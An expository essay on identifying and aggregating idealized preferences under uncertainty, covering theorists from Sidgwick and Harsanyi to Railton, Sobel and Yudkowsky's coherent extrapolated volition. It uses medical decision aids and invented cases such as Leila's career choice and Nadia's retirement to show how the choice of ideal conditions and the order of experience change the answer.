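# Identifying and aggregating idealized preferences under uncertainty

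## What idealized preferences are and what the task involves

An idealized preference is what a person would prefer under stated ideal conditions, such as full information and sound reasoning. Philosophers and economists use idealized preferences to describe what is good for someone by that person's own standards, because people's actual choices are not always a reliable guide to it. Officials who compare policies and doctors who recommend treatments face the same problem, since they often act for people who have not yet worked out what they would want.

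*Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) describes a patient called Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer. Susan dreads surgery but accepts her doctor's advice and has a mastectomy. Afterwards, a friend with breast cancer says she chose hormone therapy instead, to slow the disease, because she expected to die of something else before the cancer harmed her. Susan intensely regrets her operation. If she had considered her options more carefully, she would have refused it.

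Trials have found shifts like Susan's among real patients. In a British randomized trial, researchers gave women with abnormal menstrual bleeding a decision aid (material explaining the options and their risks and benefits) and an interview about what mattered to them. The rate of surgery fell from 48% to 38%. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid lowered the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%.

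Susan's *actual preference*, the one she acted on, was for surgery. Her *informed preference*, the one she would have formed with accurate information and some reflection, was for hormone therapy. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes informed preferences from "ideal" ones, which a person would have only with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. "Idealized preference" covers both, so it is vague unless a writer specifies the ideal conditions: how much information, what quality of reasoning, how much time, and which desires the person starts from. Susan might want one thing after an hour with a good oncologist and another if she had a perfect forecast of the rest of her life.

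### Why theorists moved away from actual preferences

On the simplest preference theory of welfare, one state of affairs is better for you than another if and only if you prefer it. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) gives a counterexample. Ahmed wants to catch the 7pm train and wrongly believes that he must leave home at 6pm. He therefore prefers leaving at 6 to leaving at 6.30, although 6.30 would be early enough and he likes being at home. Nobody would conclude that leaving at 6 is better for him. Such mistakes can be more serious in medicine. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn cite an American study in which nearly 90% of patients having an elective procedure to open narrowed heart arteries believed that it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence to the contrary.

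Poor reasoning causes a different problem by making preferences circular. Someone may prefer ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. If preferring one thing to another made it better for that person, "better for" would be circular too, which is impossible.

People's choices often also depend on how someone else presents the options, so a seller or official who controls the presentation partly controls the choice. A theorist who equates welfare with actual preference has to count the manipulated choice as good for the person manipulated.

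Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces this remedy to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who considered the view that a person's good is what they would desire if they could perfectly foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what getting it would be like. Sidgwick ultimately did not accept this view. The economist John Harsanyi did accept a view of this kind, and later writers most often start from his formulation.

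*Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi 1977) holds that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Harsanyi calls this principle preference autonomy. He argues that saying a person wants something bad for him makes sense only if it means that what he is now trying to get is inconsistent with his own preferences at some deeper level. A person's *manifest preferences* are those that show in his behaviour, including any that rest on factual error, careless logic, or strong emotions that hinder rational choice at the moment. His *true preferences* are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wants social policy to serve people's true preferences.

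Harsanyi returned to the distinction in a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. He discusses a drug addict who decides, after careful thought about the relevant facts, that he would be better off without the drug, but gives in whenever the urge comes. The addict need not be wrong about any fact. Harsanyi still takes the considered judgement as the informed preference, at least where the person shows that he is serious, for instance by seeking medical help. If the addict had decided just as carefully to keep taking the drug, Harsanyi would accept that too. He also sets aside what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic compulsion to wash one's hands, or a taste that people talk themselves into because it is fashionable.

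Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, even when they are true preferences that would survive full information. This exclusion is a moral judgement about which preferences deserve help, and it is a separate step from finding out what someone would want.

### Rankings, utilities and the planner

Much of the work on idealized preferences uses a little decision theory, which Susan's case is enough to introduce. Suppose three outcomes matter to her. In the best, she avoids surgery and the cancer never troubles her. In the middle one, she has the mastectomy and recovers. In the worst, she avoids surgery and the cancer makes her ill. An *ordinal ranking* records this order but not how much better one outcome is than another.

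To capture distance, economists use gambles. Give the best outcome a *utility number* of 1 and the worst a 0. If Susan would be indifferent between the mastectomy for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, the mastectomy gets 0.6. The *expected utility* of an option is then the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and summed:

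EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Let p be the chance that Susan's cancer never troubles her if she has hormone therapy. Hormone therapy then has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and surgery has an expected utility of 0.6. If Susan believes that p is 0.5, she chooses surgery. If p is really 0.9, her informed preference is for hormone therapy, because correcting her belief about p changes her choice without changing her values. (The figures are invented.)

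Information can also change the values themselves. Suppose Susan learns what life after a mastectomy is like for most women, finds it far more bearable than she had imagined, and now values it at 0.95. Surgery is again the better choice, even with p at 0.9. An adviser who corrected her beliefs about the odds but kept her old valuations would recommend the wrong treatment.

Expected utility theory assumes that a person can rank every pair of options, but many people cannot. An *incomplete preference* leaves some pairs unranked, which is different from treating them as equally good. If Susan were exactly indifferent between two treatments, a slightly shorter hospital stay for one would make her prefer it. If she cannot rank them, she may still be unable to do so after learning that one has a shorter stay.

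A *frame* is a feature of how a choice is presented that can change what people choose but that the analyst assumes does not change what is good for them. If one doctor says that 90 in 100 patients survive an operation and another says that 10 in 100 die, they have presented the same fact in two frames. Someone has to judge whether the assumption holds, because this can't be inferred from data on choices.

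A *planner* is anyone, real or imagined, who must choose for others, such as a doctor, a ministry, or the impartial observer of moral philosophy. Under the *Pareto principle*, society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. (Harsanyi's version is a little stronger because it requires only that somebody prefers the option and nobody has the opposite preference.) A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns individuals' well-being into a ranking of options for society. For example, it might rank options by everyone's average utility or only by how well the worst-off person does. Harsanyi proved that if a planner accepts the Pareto principle, and both the planner and every individual obey expected utility theory, then the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

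### What makes something good for a person, and what indicates it

People who agree that idealized preferences matter may mean two different things. On the *constitutive* reading, a person's idealized preference for an option makes it good for her. As Sobel (2009) puts it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the right sort of desire grounds the truth about someone's good and does not merely track it. On the *evidential* reading, something else makes her life go well, perhaps happiness, health or friendship, and her idealized preferences are a good instrument for detecting it. They are like a watch, which can track the time more or less closely but does not determine it.

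Economists have held both positions. According to Heathwood, early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou took welfare to consist of states of consciousness, and used desires only to link those states to a measure in money. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson, 2009) proposes a return to treating preferences as evidence of welfare, so that economists can use them without committing to any philosophical theory of well-being.

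On the constitutive reading, an investigator needs evidence only about what the person would prefer under the ideal conditions. A survey showing that women like Susan report higher life satisfaction after surgery might be a clue to her idealized preference, but it could not override that preference. The ideal conditions must be specified correctly, however. If two specifications lead to different preferences for Susan, they also give different accounts of what is good for her, and there is no independent fact about her good that could decide between them.

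On the evidential reading, the investigator must show that preferences are reliable evidence of well-being. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the three assumptions that Hausman needs: people have true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, they are competent judges of what is conducive to their well-being, and their choices aim at their own well-being. Idealizing does much to secure true beliefs and probably helps with competence, but it does not make choices self-interested. In one of Hersch's examples, a person knowingly drinks poisoned water because nothing else will convince the authorities that the supply for millions of people is poisoned. She is well informed, but her choice is not evidence of what is good for her. Constitutive theorists face the same case and usually respond by counting only self-regarding preferences,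 as Greaves and Lederman do.

Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are in some sense our best evidence of well-being. Hausman suggests using platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to well-being and illness diminishes it, to identify the situations in which people judge well. Hersch replies that the same platitudes can also support the use of life-satisfaction surveys and objective measures such as life expectancy. When those measures and people's preferences favour different policies, the evidential account gives no reason to follow the preferences. This argument seems correct, but it is compatible with the modest claim that preferences are useful evidence. Anyone who thinks they are the *best* evidence would need to compare them with the other measures.

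### The steps of the task

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn want doctors to make a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. The doctor forms a provisional view from data on other patients, then revises it in conversation with the patient. Identifying and aggregating idealized preferences in general follows the same basic process, with more steps.

The planner first has to specify the ideal conditions, because they determine which preferences to look for. The next step is *elicitation*, which is any procedure for getting people to reveal their preferences through choices, prices or answers. Some responses will reflect confusion or how the options were framed, so the planner sets the suspect choices aside and keeps the rest as *welfare-relevant choices*. These will rarely cover the question at hand (Susan never chose under full information), so the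 planner has to infer the missing preference. If the decision affects many people, the planner must also combine their preferences into one ranking.

Uncertainty enters in several places, and it helps to keep apart three sorts that call for different treatment.

One is uncertainty about *what the person would prefer*. Harsanyi calls informed preferences theoretical constructs, because nobody can observe them directly, as one can observe a choice. Guesses about them can be badly wrong. According to figures that Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn cite, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Even good data may not settle an individual case. In the British trial, the decision aid lowered the rate of surgery from 48% to 38%. From these two percentages one can infer only that the aid would turn between 10 and 48 women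 in every 100 away from surgery. The number would be 10 if no one switched to surgery. It would be 48 if all the women who would otherwise have had surgery declined it and 38 of the other 52 chose it, which is hardly plausible but consistent with the data. Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but not to one value. A planner who also has no single set of probabilities to put on the possibilities within the range faces *ambiguity*.

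A different doubt is whether people have such preferences at all. Fumagalli reports that Robert Sugden and other critics see no general reason for economists to think that people already have well-informed, consistent preferences. Fumagalli himself defends informed preferences, but the economist Douglas Bernheim, on whose work he draws, also holds that people often weigh up the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose. If so, Susan may have had no preference about hormone therapy until somebody asked her, and the way they asked may have helped to form it. The planner may not be able to tell from the data which doubt applies. If a person's answers change from week to week, they might be noisy measurements of a settled preference, or they might accurately reflect that the person has none. More data would help only in the first case.

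The last uncertainty is about how to compare people, and it would remain even if the planner knew every individual's idealized preferences perfectly. As Greaves and Lederman explain, Emily's preferences give one ranking and Faruk's give another, and nothing in either ranking links it to the other. Utility numbers can't be used to link them, because their zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, if Emily's utilities are 0.9 for policy X and 0.5 for policy Y, and Faruk's are 0.2 and 0.5, the totals are 1.1 for X and 1.0 for Y, so a planner who adds utilities picks X. If Faruk's numbers are doubled to 0.4 and 1.0, they still describe exactly the same preferences, including his preferences over gambles, but the totals become 1.3 and 1.5, and the planner picks Y.

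To choose between the two scales, the planner must judge whether Emily would lose more from Y than Faruk would from X, which is an *interpersonal comparison*. Other social welfare functions may instead require a comparison of levels, meaning a judgement about who is worse off under a given policy. The Pareto principle requires neither kind of comparison, but it cannot rank X and Y because Emily and Faruk disagree about them.

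## Choosing the ideal conditions

A planner who tried to apply Harsanyi's definition of true preferences to a real person would soon need more detail. Choosing the ideal conditions is like writing a specification for an engineer, and it has to settle at least these points:

- which facts the idealized person knows;
- how vividly she grasps them (knowing that an illness is painful is different from remembering the pain);
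- which errors of reasoning she no longer makes;
- how long she has to think;
- which of her present desires she keeps;
- whether she then chooses for herself, as she has become, or advises the person she was.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

*The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick 1907) defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course of action open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick specifies "now" because some kinds of conduct change people's desires, so that they come to want a lesser good more than a greater one. A man who lives until death "the life of a contented pig" when he might have been something better would say, if asked later, that he liked his life. Sidgwick's definition relies instead on what the man would want at the outset, with all the alternatives in view.

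Richard Brandt replaced this foresight with a procedure. In his *cognitive psychotherapy*, as Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly brings to mind information relevant to her desires, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times. Brandt took from real therapies only the parts that work through facts and logic. He excluded the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values. A person's desire is *irrational* if she would lose it under this treatment, and *rational* otherwise. The test covers things people want for their own sake, so it can be used to criticise a person's ends as well as her means.

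A desire can pass Brandt's test just because information cannot change it. Brandt accepted that some desires learned very firmly at an early age may be like this, and that they count as rational. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and job, would then count as rational too. He suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that facts and logic cannot affect. Harsanyi's treatment of the addict is more plausible here, because it puts the addict's considered judgement above the urge, while Brandt's definition depends only on whether the urge survives.

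Information and experience may also change a person so much that what she wants for herself no longer suits the person she was. Heathwood quotes James Griffin's example of caviar. Griffin might want some if he had learned to appreciate it, but giving it to him before then would do him no favour. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has experienced the joy of proving theorems. That self wants to tackle a hard mathematical problem, but this wish has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

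Peter Railton's solution was to make the informed self an adviser to the actual self. On his account, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and without cognitive errors or lapses of instrumental rationality (fitting means to ends). So the informed Griffin can love caviar and still not want anyone to serve it to the actual Griffin.

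Heathwood points out that the adviser might not wish the actual person well, and might feel only disdain for someone so ignorant. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent makes the account circular, since a benevolent adviser wants what is good for the person, which is what the account was supposed to define. Shemmer adds that even a friendly adviser needs some standard for adjusting his own desires to fit someone else's circumstances, and Railton does not supply one. Shemmer considers a minimal standard, which requires the adviser to be able to justify the advice to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. If the adviser undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, he would like the actual person to convert too, but that wish fails the standard. Shemmer argues that even the best reading of Railton's theory conflicts with ordinary intuitions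 about well-being.

Other philosophers idealize much less. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, such as the belief that the petrol she is about to drink is gin. David Lewis required a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. These versions avoid the disputed assumption that anyone could be fully informed about all the lives open to her.

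### One choice under three specifications

In an invented case, Leila is choosing between a job at a law firm and training as a primary school teacher. She prefers teaching because she believes that the firm's lawyers work every weekend, but they rarely do. She also badly wants to be rich, for its own sake, because she grew up poor, although she now has enough to live on comfortably.

A limited specification corrects her belief about weekends and changes nothing else. Leila now prefers the law firm, which pays far more.

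Brandt's specification also tests Leila's desire for wealth. He thought that severe deprivation in childhood could produce mistaken desires of this kind. Suppose she would lose the desire if she reminded herself often and vividly of where it came from and that more money would do little to change her life. She would then prefer teaching, which she would find more absorbing.

Railton's adviser has lost the desire for wealth too, but has to consider Leila as she is. Leila is not going to have the therapy, and as a teacher she would lie awake worrying about money for years. The adviser therefore wants her to join the law firm. (If she could shed the desire easily, the adviser might want her to do that and then teach, since Railton's formula covers what she should want as well as what she should pursue.)

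Leila actually preferred teaching, and each change to the specified ideal conditions has reversed the answer. On the constitutive reading, no independent fact about her good can settle which answer is right, so the planner has to defend the choice of conditions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a much more ambitious specification. He thought programmers should give an extremely powerful AI the goal of working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".

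Yudkowsky illustrates the clause about being the people we wish we were with Fred, who decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense (his *volition*). Yudkowsky includes the clause about growing up together because people form their wishes around other people. He does not want to model the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell.

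Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If the best available model gives you a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are. At a short distance you would readily agree. At a medium distance you would need long education and argument first. At a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

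The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and where no strong disagreement opposes them. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would also require less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, that would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecake, but not to fill our lives with it. Where the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

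Yudkowsky called the three measures ad hoc, and in the same paper he began to doubt the rules about agreement, because they might make it too hard to replace a poor first design with a better one. He proposed only an initial procedure, which could rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. Each person's volition would also include only the desires that the person would want included. Somebody still has to choose the procedure that finds out what people would want, even though this approach seems to let them write their own specification. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions may lead to different final ones. One argument in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that it would be better to establish what people agree on first and extrapolate from that, rather than the reverse as Yudkowsky proposes, because agreement becomes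 harder to find the further one extrapolates.

### How far to go

Stronger idealization removes more error, but it is harder to check. Anyone can tell Leila about the weekends and see what she chooses. A therapist could attempt Brandt's procedure, but if her desire for wealth survived fifty sessions, nobody could be sure it would survive fifty more. Railton's adviser is hypothetical, so the planner has to infer the advice from a theory of Leila's psychology, and an error in that theory would be hard to detect.

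The result may also lose its connection with what the person cares about. Leila would immediately accept the correction about weekends, but she might disagree for years if someone told her that her ambition was a relic of childhood poverty. Shemmer reports a version of this worry from Connie Rosati, who argues that a person may deny that the fully informed self is really her, and so be unmoved by what that self wants.

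For ordinary life, Yudkowsky recommends extrapolating a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because we extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is decisive, though Yudkowsky notes that society makes exceptions, such as between parents and children. A doctor or ministry could use the same rule. They might also follow Yudkowsky in letting a more speculative extrapolation block a decision but never require one. Such a veto works when there is a safe default, as when a patient can postpone an irreversible operation. It doesn't help Leila, because turning down one career means taking the other.

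### Why idealize at all?

David Enoch has asked why someone who thinks that desires make things good should idealize them. In Sobel's account of the challenge, a new battery improves a watch only because the watch does not determine the time. Improving a person's desires would make sense in the same way if they were evidence of what is good, but subjectivists reject this evidential reading. They can reply that idealized desires give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but Enoch considers this ad hoc because a theory needs some rationale beyond getting the right answers.

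Sobel replies that the idealization does track independent facts, but they are facts about what the options are like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, an experimenter might vary the order of the flavours and have her cleanse her palate between tastings. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour without presupposing a correct favourite. Sobel thinks that if someone wants a thing only because she misunderstands it, her desire is in a sense not really for that thing. Enoch concedes that his argument does not defeat theorists who propose to revise our ordinary concept of value, and Sobel counts Brandt, Railton and Lewis among them. Enoch rejects Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

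I find Sobel's reply convincing for the parts of a specification that give the person an accurate view of her options. It does not justify making her cleverer or kinder, or giving her a thousand years to think, so those clauses need their own defence. Yudkowsky could defend some of them by appealing to wishes people already have, such as Fred's wish to stop hating, but that would justify only the changes they wish for.

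In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) argues for dropping idealization entirely. He argues that a theory based on actual desires can deal with false beliefs in a principled way, and that a desire can be caused by a false belief without contributing any less to someone's well-being. Heathwood attributes to him the view that there are no desires for things merely as means. If so, Ahmed desired to catch the train, not to leave home at 6, and leaving at 6.30 satisfies that desire.

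Some mistaken desires are for things wanted for their own sake, rather than as means to something else. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie in this way, without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He argues that eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because the resulting illness will frustrate many of his other desires. So he does not have to assume that an informed version of himself would stop wanting the pie.

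Sobel describes someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire to. This case looks harder for Murphy to answer. A defender of actual desires could reply that she will want the taste once she has it, and that this future desire counts. That reply seems philosophically adequate, but it saves a planner little work. To compare Leila's two careers, the planner would still have to predict the desires she would form in each, including the career she never enters.

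### Adaptive preferences

People who cannot get what they want sometimes stop wanting it. For example, a woman whose community never sent girls to school might say she does not want to learn to read. Such *adaptive preferences* are often used to argue for idealizing, because a theory based on actual desires seems to imply that an oppressed person who has learned to want very little is doing well.

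Removing false beliefs will change her preference not to read only if it rests on one, such as a belief that women cannot learn. Lewis's accurate imagination might do more, by showing her what reading is like. Sidgwick's foresight might too, but it covers only the courses of action open to her. If no school will take her, reading may not be among them, even though the lack of a school produced her preference. On Brandt's definition, her preference is rational if, because of her upbringing, information would not change it. Railton's adviser could want her to want to read even though she doesn't, but the adviser starts from her psychology and may share her preference if it is deep enough. In Yudkowsky's version, the result depends largely on whether she wishes she were different, or would come to wish it after growing up farther with other people, some of whom read.

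A theorist could add a further condition, such as counting only desires formed autonomously. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that this is a mistake and that adaptive preferences are a reason not to idealize. He thinks a subjectivist who does not idealize can still explain why the woman's well-being should not be restricted to fulfilling her adapted wishes. One possible explanation is that she has other desires that never adapted. She may already want to check what a trader has written in his ledger, or to send her son a letter nobody else has seen, and a planner could find this out by asking her.

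## Whether ideal conditions yield one answer

Leila's answers differed because each specification described a different informed Leila. Even if we settled on one specification, two informed Leilas might both satisfy it and still disagree, or it might be that nobody recognisably like her could satisfy it. In either case, on the constitutive reading, there would be no fact about which career is better for her.

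Philosophers had a good reason to make a person's good depend on her motives. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) asks why someone should take an interest in her own good if it need not connect with her motives. But information and experience can change those motives, and if they can change them in more than one direction, there may be more than one answer to what is good for her.

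### Lives that must be known from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that identifying well-being with fully informed preferences is unworkable. The main argument has these steps:

1. A preference between two lives is fully informed only if the person who holds it appreciates what each life is like for whoever lives it.
2. Nobody can appreciate certain lives without experiencing them.
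3. Experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. An adviser who lives the lives one after another will therefore get a distorted impression of the later ones.
5. An adviser who forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end, must judge those lives from a standpoint that she never had while living them.
6. So no single adviser can appreciate all the lives, and there is no fully informed preference among them.

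A fisherman on a remote island may be contented partly because he has never heard of any other way to live. An adviser who has already been a surgeon in a large city can't experience his life as he does, because she knows what she is missing. Amnesia would let her live each life afresh, but when her memories return, the fisherman's contentment may look to her like mere ignorance, even though it didn't feel that way when she was living his life.

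A post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author describes further objections from the same article. The amnesia procedure might drive the adviser insane, and perhaps it would do the same to anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for him. An adviser who stayed sane might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. The adviser's outlook would also change over time, so there would be a series of advisers who disagree. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their outlooks against each other. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, cites Allan Gibbard's defence of an old view that comparing utility is as much a problem within one person's life as between people.

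Step 2 is the easiest to resist. A person can rank ten years in solitary confinement below ten years of the fisherman's life without experiencing the confinement. Testimony, biographies and people's behaviour are indirect evidence of what an informed self would prefer, and they can settle lopsided comparisons like this one. This evidence helps less when the lives are close in value, or when the witnesses' own lives have shaped their standards. Loeb, who largely agrees with Sobel, adds that it might take lifetimes to learn enough. Requiring a person to learn only the science of her own day would shorten the task, but it would make her good depend implausibly on when she lived.

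Another reply replaces the single adviser with a parliament. Defending Yudkowsky's proposal, crazy88 and a co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, who then vote and trade with one another. No member needs amnesia, and the voting combines their conflicting views. They admit that some members might still conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, and that no member could compare her life with all the others. If most paths led to madness, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad.

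The parliament is proposed as a way to estimate what a person values, not as a definition of it. The distinction matters because the same members can elect different winners under different voting rules. Someone estimating a person's values can tolerate some error from the choice of rule, but someone who defines the person's good by the parliament's result would have to explain why one rule settles it.

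### Whether the informed self speaks for the actual one

Rosati doubts that a fully informed adviser would have any authority even if she existed, because a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel empathy to understand fully how this hurts them, and will probably want her to be gentler. The woman herself lacks empathy and may be unmoved by the advice.

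Norlin notes that whether real people would care what their advisers wanted is an empirical question. Shemmer builds part of the connection between a person and their adviser into the theory. On his reading, the informed self can reasonably want me to want only what I could rationally come to want by some particular route, and this depends on what the informed self could reliably convey to me. The restriction would rule out advice that the blunt friend had no rational way to accept, and it also makes the content of the advice depend on the route.

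Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her present motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of her motivational system. This is a good answer for the blunt friend if she already wishes she were kinder, but Rosati's objection stands if she has no such ideal.

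Her other argument, that the adviser is impossible, bears directly on determinacy. The ice-cream experiment in the previous section worked because tasting one flavour leaves a person's tastes much as they were. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. In Norlin's reconstruction, an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

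Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine. He also points out that the argument works only against theories that require the adviser to know everything about her options. A theory that required only the knowledge the person is *capable* of having might avoid this objection. This seems right, but what someone is capable of appreciating may depend on what she has already experienced.

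### The same facts by different routes

Richard Brandt required people to bring the relevant facts to mind vividly. In a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good", David Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which can move people differently. A statistic, a photograph and a diary might all accurately represent a famine. A donor who studied the photographs might give to famine relief, while one who studied the statistics might give to malaria prevention. Requiring both donors to be as vivid as possible doesn't determine which medium they should use. They could study everything, but the order in which they did so might also affect their choice.

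An invented example shows how much the order of experiences might matter. Nadia is about to retire and values solitude and company equally, giving each a weight of 50. To learn what each is really like, she plans to spend a month at a silent retreat and a month touring with a theatre troupe. Suppose she gets more out of an experience if she already values what it offers, so each month raises the matching weight by 60% of its current size, up to a maximum of 100, and lowers the other weight to keep the total at 100.

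If Nadia goes to the retreat first, her weight on solitude rises from 50 to 80, leaving 20 for company. The theatre month then raises the weight on company by 60%, from 20 to 32, leaving 68 for solitude. If she goes to the theatre first, she ends with 32 on solitude and 68 on company.

She can retire to an island cottage (9 out of 10 for solitude, 2 for company), a city flat (3 and 8) or a house beside a motorway (2 and 1). The cottage's score after the retreat-first order is 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 2 = 6.76. The others follow in the same way:

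| Home | Retreat first | Theatre first |
|---|---|---|
| Island cottage | 6.76 | 4.24 |
| City flat | 4.60 | 6.40 |
| House beside motorway | 1.68 | 1.32 |

Both Nadias have had the same two experiences, and neither has a false belief about the homes. More experience would push them further apart. A second retreat would raise the first Nadia's weight on solitude to 100, after which the theatre could not change it, and the second Nadia would reach the opposite extreme.

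One could object that a preference that depends on the order of learning must contain an error of reasoning. But correcting the error would require saying which Nadia overvalues something, and what she overvalues. Her original equal weights can't determine this, because she went on the trips to test them. The two Nadias can't settle the matter by choosing the better order either, because each can approve of the order that led to her current values. The actual Nadia could choose the order in advance, but she may be torn about that too, or choose differently on different days.

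Defenders of idealization often concede that this path dependence is possible but hope that different routes will converge in practice. The example also depends on an assumption about Nadia's psychology. If each month had added 30 points to its own side regardless of her weights at the time, both orders would have ended with 50 points on each side.

### Transformative experiences and the value of health

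Ordinary people face something like the fisherman's problem without any idealized adviser. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences *transformative*, such as becoming a parent, emigrating or going to war. People must choose between new lives, or between a new life and their current one, without being able to imagine the new life properly. Paul and her co-authors observe in a chapter that people balk at making big decisions impersonally, even if they are comfortable making trivial ones that way. But people also readily use impersonal sources, such as online ratings, to help with important decisions, they point out. A childless couple could likewise ask how satisfied most parents are, but the parents' answers would reflect standards they acquired as parents.

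Health researchers have measured how much valuations differ with experience, often with a *time trade-off*, which asks how many years of full health someone would accept in place of a longer period in worse health. A person who considers ten years on kidney dialysis equivalent to 3.9 healthy years values dialysis at 0.39. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, members of the public valued it at 0.39 on average, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56.

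This difference could change a health service's priorities. Sparing someone ten years of dialysis is worth 6.1 healthy years by the public's figure and 4.4 by the patients'. A treatment that keeps someone alive on dialysis for ten more years is worth 3.9 healthy years by the public's figure and 5.6 by the patients'.

Part of the gap looks like a mistake by the public. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people report their moods on handheld computers repeatedly for a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people who tried to predict the effect of dialysis on mood failed to foresee how well patients adapt. Information could correct this error, although mood is only one of the things people care about.

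Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) surveyed people living with a colostomy (a surgical opening in the abdomen for waste), people who had had one reversed, and people who had never had one. The former patients knew the condition from experience, but they valued life with it less than current patients did, which is harder to explain by ignorance. They may have misremembered it. They may also have judged it by the standards of the life they had returned to, as one would expect from Sobel's argument. The groups may have differed in other ways too, since people weren't randomly assigned to them. The result still shows that an investigator can't find the informed valuation simply by asking people with experience, because they disagree.

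### Settling for less than a complete ranking

In defending informed preferences, Fumagalli accepts that critics have cast doubt on theories based on what he calls ideal preferences. The theories he defends require accurate information and some consistency, and let the exact requirements vary with the choice. A person can meet these conditions without living every possible life, so Sobel's argument does not apply to these theories.

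According to critics such as Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, however, economists often cannot tell which of a person's conflicting preferences are the informed ones. Fumagalli replies that the conditions can at least narrow the possibilities. If someone's willingness to pay for a good varies with how the choice is framed, an economist may still be able to set plausible lower and upper bounds. Suppose the bounds on what a resident would pay for a new park are £20 and £35. Charging her £15 makes her better off and charging her £40 makes her worse off, but the bounds don't settle whether she is better or worse off at £27.

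Fumagalli also thinks the critics exaggerate the ambiguity, because satisfying well-informed, consistent preferences tends to serve people better than satisfying ill-informed, inconsistent ones. This helps us choose between conflicting preferences when one of them rests on a mistake, but not between those of the two Nadias, who are equally well informed and consistent.

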